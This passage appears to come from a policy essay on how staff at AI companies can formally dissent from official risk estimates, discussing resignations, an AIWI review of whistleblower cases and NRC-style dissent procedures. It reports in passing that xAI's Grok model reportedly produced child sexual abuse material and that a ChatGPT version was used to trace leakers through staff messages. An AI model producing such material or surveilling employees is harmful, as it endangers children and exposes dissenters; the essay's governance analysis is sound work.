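Someone could consistently accept both Coxon's risk estimate, "more likely than not", and Anthropic's judgment in its August report that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations was "low". Anthropic was assessing its own models at the time, while Coxon was predicting where the whole industry's course would lead. To get an answer from a review panel, he would have had to pick a particular finding, perhaps a test that he thought had underestimated a model, and explain what was wrong with it.

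Even a panel that agreed with him might not have changed what Anthropic did. Hubinger accepted the danger and stayed at the company, so the two disagreed largely about how to respond, which is a decision more for directors and governments than for specialists. Publishing staff objections beside the risk report would have been more useful here, because readers could have learned how many of Anthropic's researchers shared his view before one of them resigned.

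At the same hearing, Menin asked the AI companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer had a point, since even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would justify extreme caution, but employees cannot show that their company's estimate is wrong if the company will not give one.

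Dwyer offered another standard, that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. An employee could dispute whether the case for a particular model was strong enough, and reviewers could answer the objection without agreeing on a percentage.

David Robinson also resigned and went public, but he had worked much closer to OpenAI's official judgments, having written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic published on 3 October, he argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that the problem was the company's culture. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and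 that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's main complaint was about how OpenAI decides to launch, and no panel could have ruled on a whole company's culture. But if he had doubts about any of the 12 reports, a procedure like non-concurrence at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would have suited him well, because a document's own author can use it. At each of the 12 launches, he could have put a specific doubt on record while it could still affect the decision.

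The most recent reports concern unreleased models. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen sources, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026). That is a large number for a news story but a tiny share of the two workforces, so it cannot show how common the view is.

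An official risk estimate is supposed to answer whether a model is safe to release. These employees may not have disagreed with their employers on that question. A company that is holding a model back may share its staff's doubts, and Axios had reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release one such model. The disagreement would become definite when executives drafted a finding that the model was safe enough. If specialists could formally refuse to sign that draft, the directors would know how many had refused, and why, before they approved the launch.

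### The 22 cases collected by AIWI

AIWI reviewed more than 70 earlier cases in which employees of AI and technology companies spoke up, and published 22 of them. Six involve people who gave their names, and sixteen are anonymous disclosures to journalists. AIWI relied on public sources such as news reports, congressional records and the whistleblowers' own accounts. It asked the named people for comment but did not contact the companies.

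| | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI | About a risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Departure terms that barred criticism | Public scrutiny of such terms | No; about contracts |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | The company knew of harm from its products and hid it | New online safety laws in the EU and UK | No; about concealment |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A secret, censored search engine for China | Google ended the project | No; about ethics |
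| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle safety | A recall of 2 million vehicles; he won two lawsuits but is still unemployed | Partly |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that could produce violent and sexualised pictures | Updated safety features; the product stayed on the market | Partly |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked her research on AI risks | A congressional inquiry and changes to Google's AI ethics work | Closest of the six |

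AIWI found that in all six cases the person first tried internal channels, then went outside the company, and that some change at the company followed. The first two findings are almost certain to hold for cases taken from the news, because journalists usually have nothing to report when a manager accepts an engineer's objection and corrects the estimate.

Suppose staff raise 100 concerns at each of two companies. The first company settles 90 internally, the second settles 50, and half of the unsettled concerns at each reach the press. A researcher reading the news would find 5 cases at the first company and 25 at the second, all of them failures of the internal channel. She could not work out either company's failure rate without knowing how many concerns its staff had raised.

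The third finding probably has the opposite bias. People remember a public warning partly because something happened afterwards, so a collection of well-known cases will tend to leave out warnings that achieved nothing. AIWI's cases may therefore make internal channels look less effective than they are and going public look more effective than it is. AIWI admits it does not know how directly Kokotajlo's case influenced later laws.

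The cases are better evidence about what can go wrong, and Gebru's is the most relevant to technical dissent. In 2020 Google refused to let her and her co-authors publish a paper on the dangers of large language models. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper omitted relevant work and did not meet the company's standard. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had said. Google declined to tell her and said it accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her. She was asking for much of what the NRC gives a dissenter in a differing professional opinion (DPO) case, including named reviewers and written reasons. Reviewers for an academic conference accepted the paper, which appeared in 2021, after she had left Google.

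The sixteen anonymous disclosures date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces named disclosure, although the comparison depends on which cases it chose to publish. Many of the anonymous disclosures are about misconduct or company policy. One concerned a Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors. In another, xAI workers said the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material.

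OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a special version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and identify who had seen the leaked information. A company could use the same method to find out who wrote an anonymous technical objection. An anonymous dissent channel therefore needs a rule against trying to identify its users, and someone outside the security team to check that the company follows it.

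Only one of the anonymous disclosures that AIWI describes in detail is clearly about the analysis behind a risk estimate. In April 2025, the Financial Times published claims by people familiar with OpenAI's testing that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. They said that one earlier round of testing had revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made testing faster and that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released.

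Reviewers from outside the launch team could have checked both of OpenAI's answers by repeating a sample of the tests on the released version and testing for two months instead of a few days. Any new dangers would have shown that the short tests were missing something, while finding none would have given the company much better evidence for its reply than an assurance to a newspaper.
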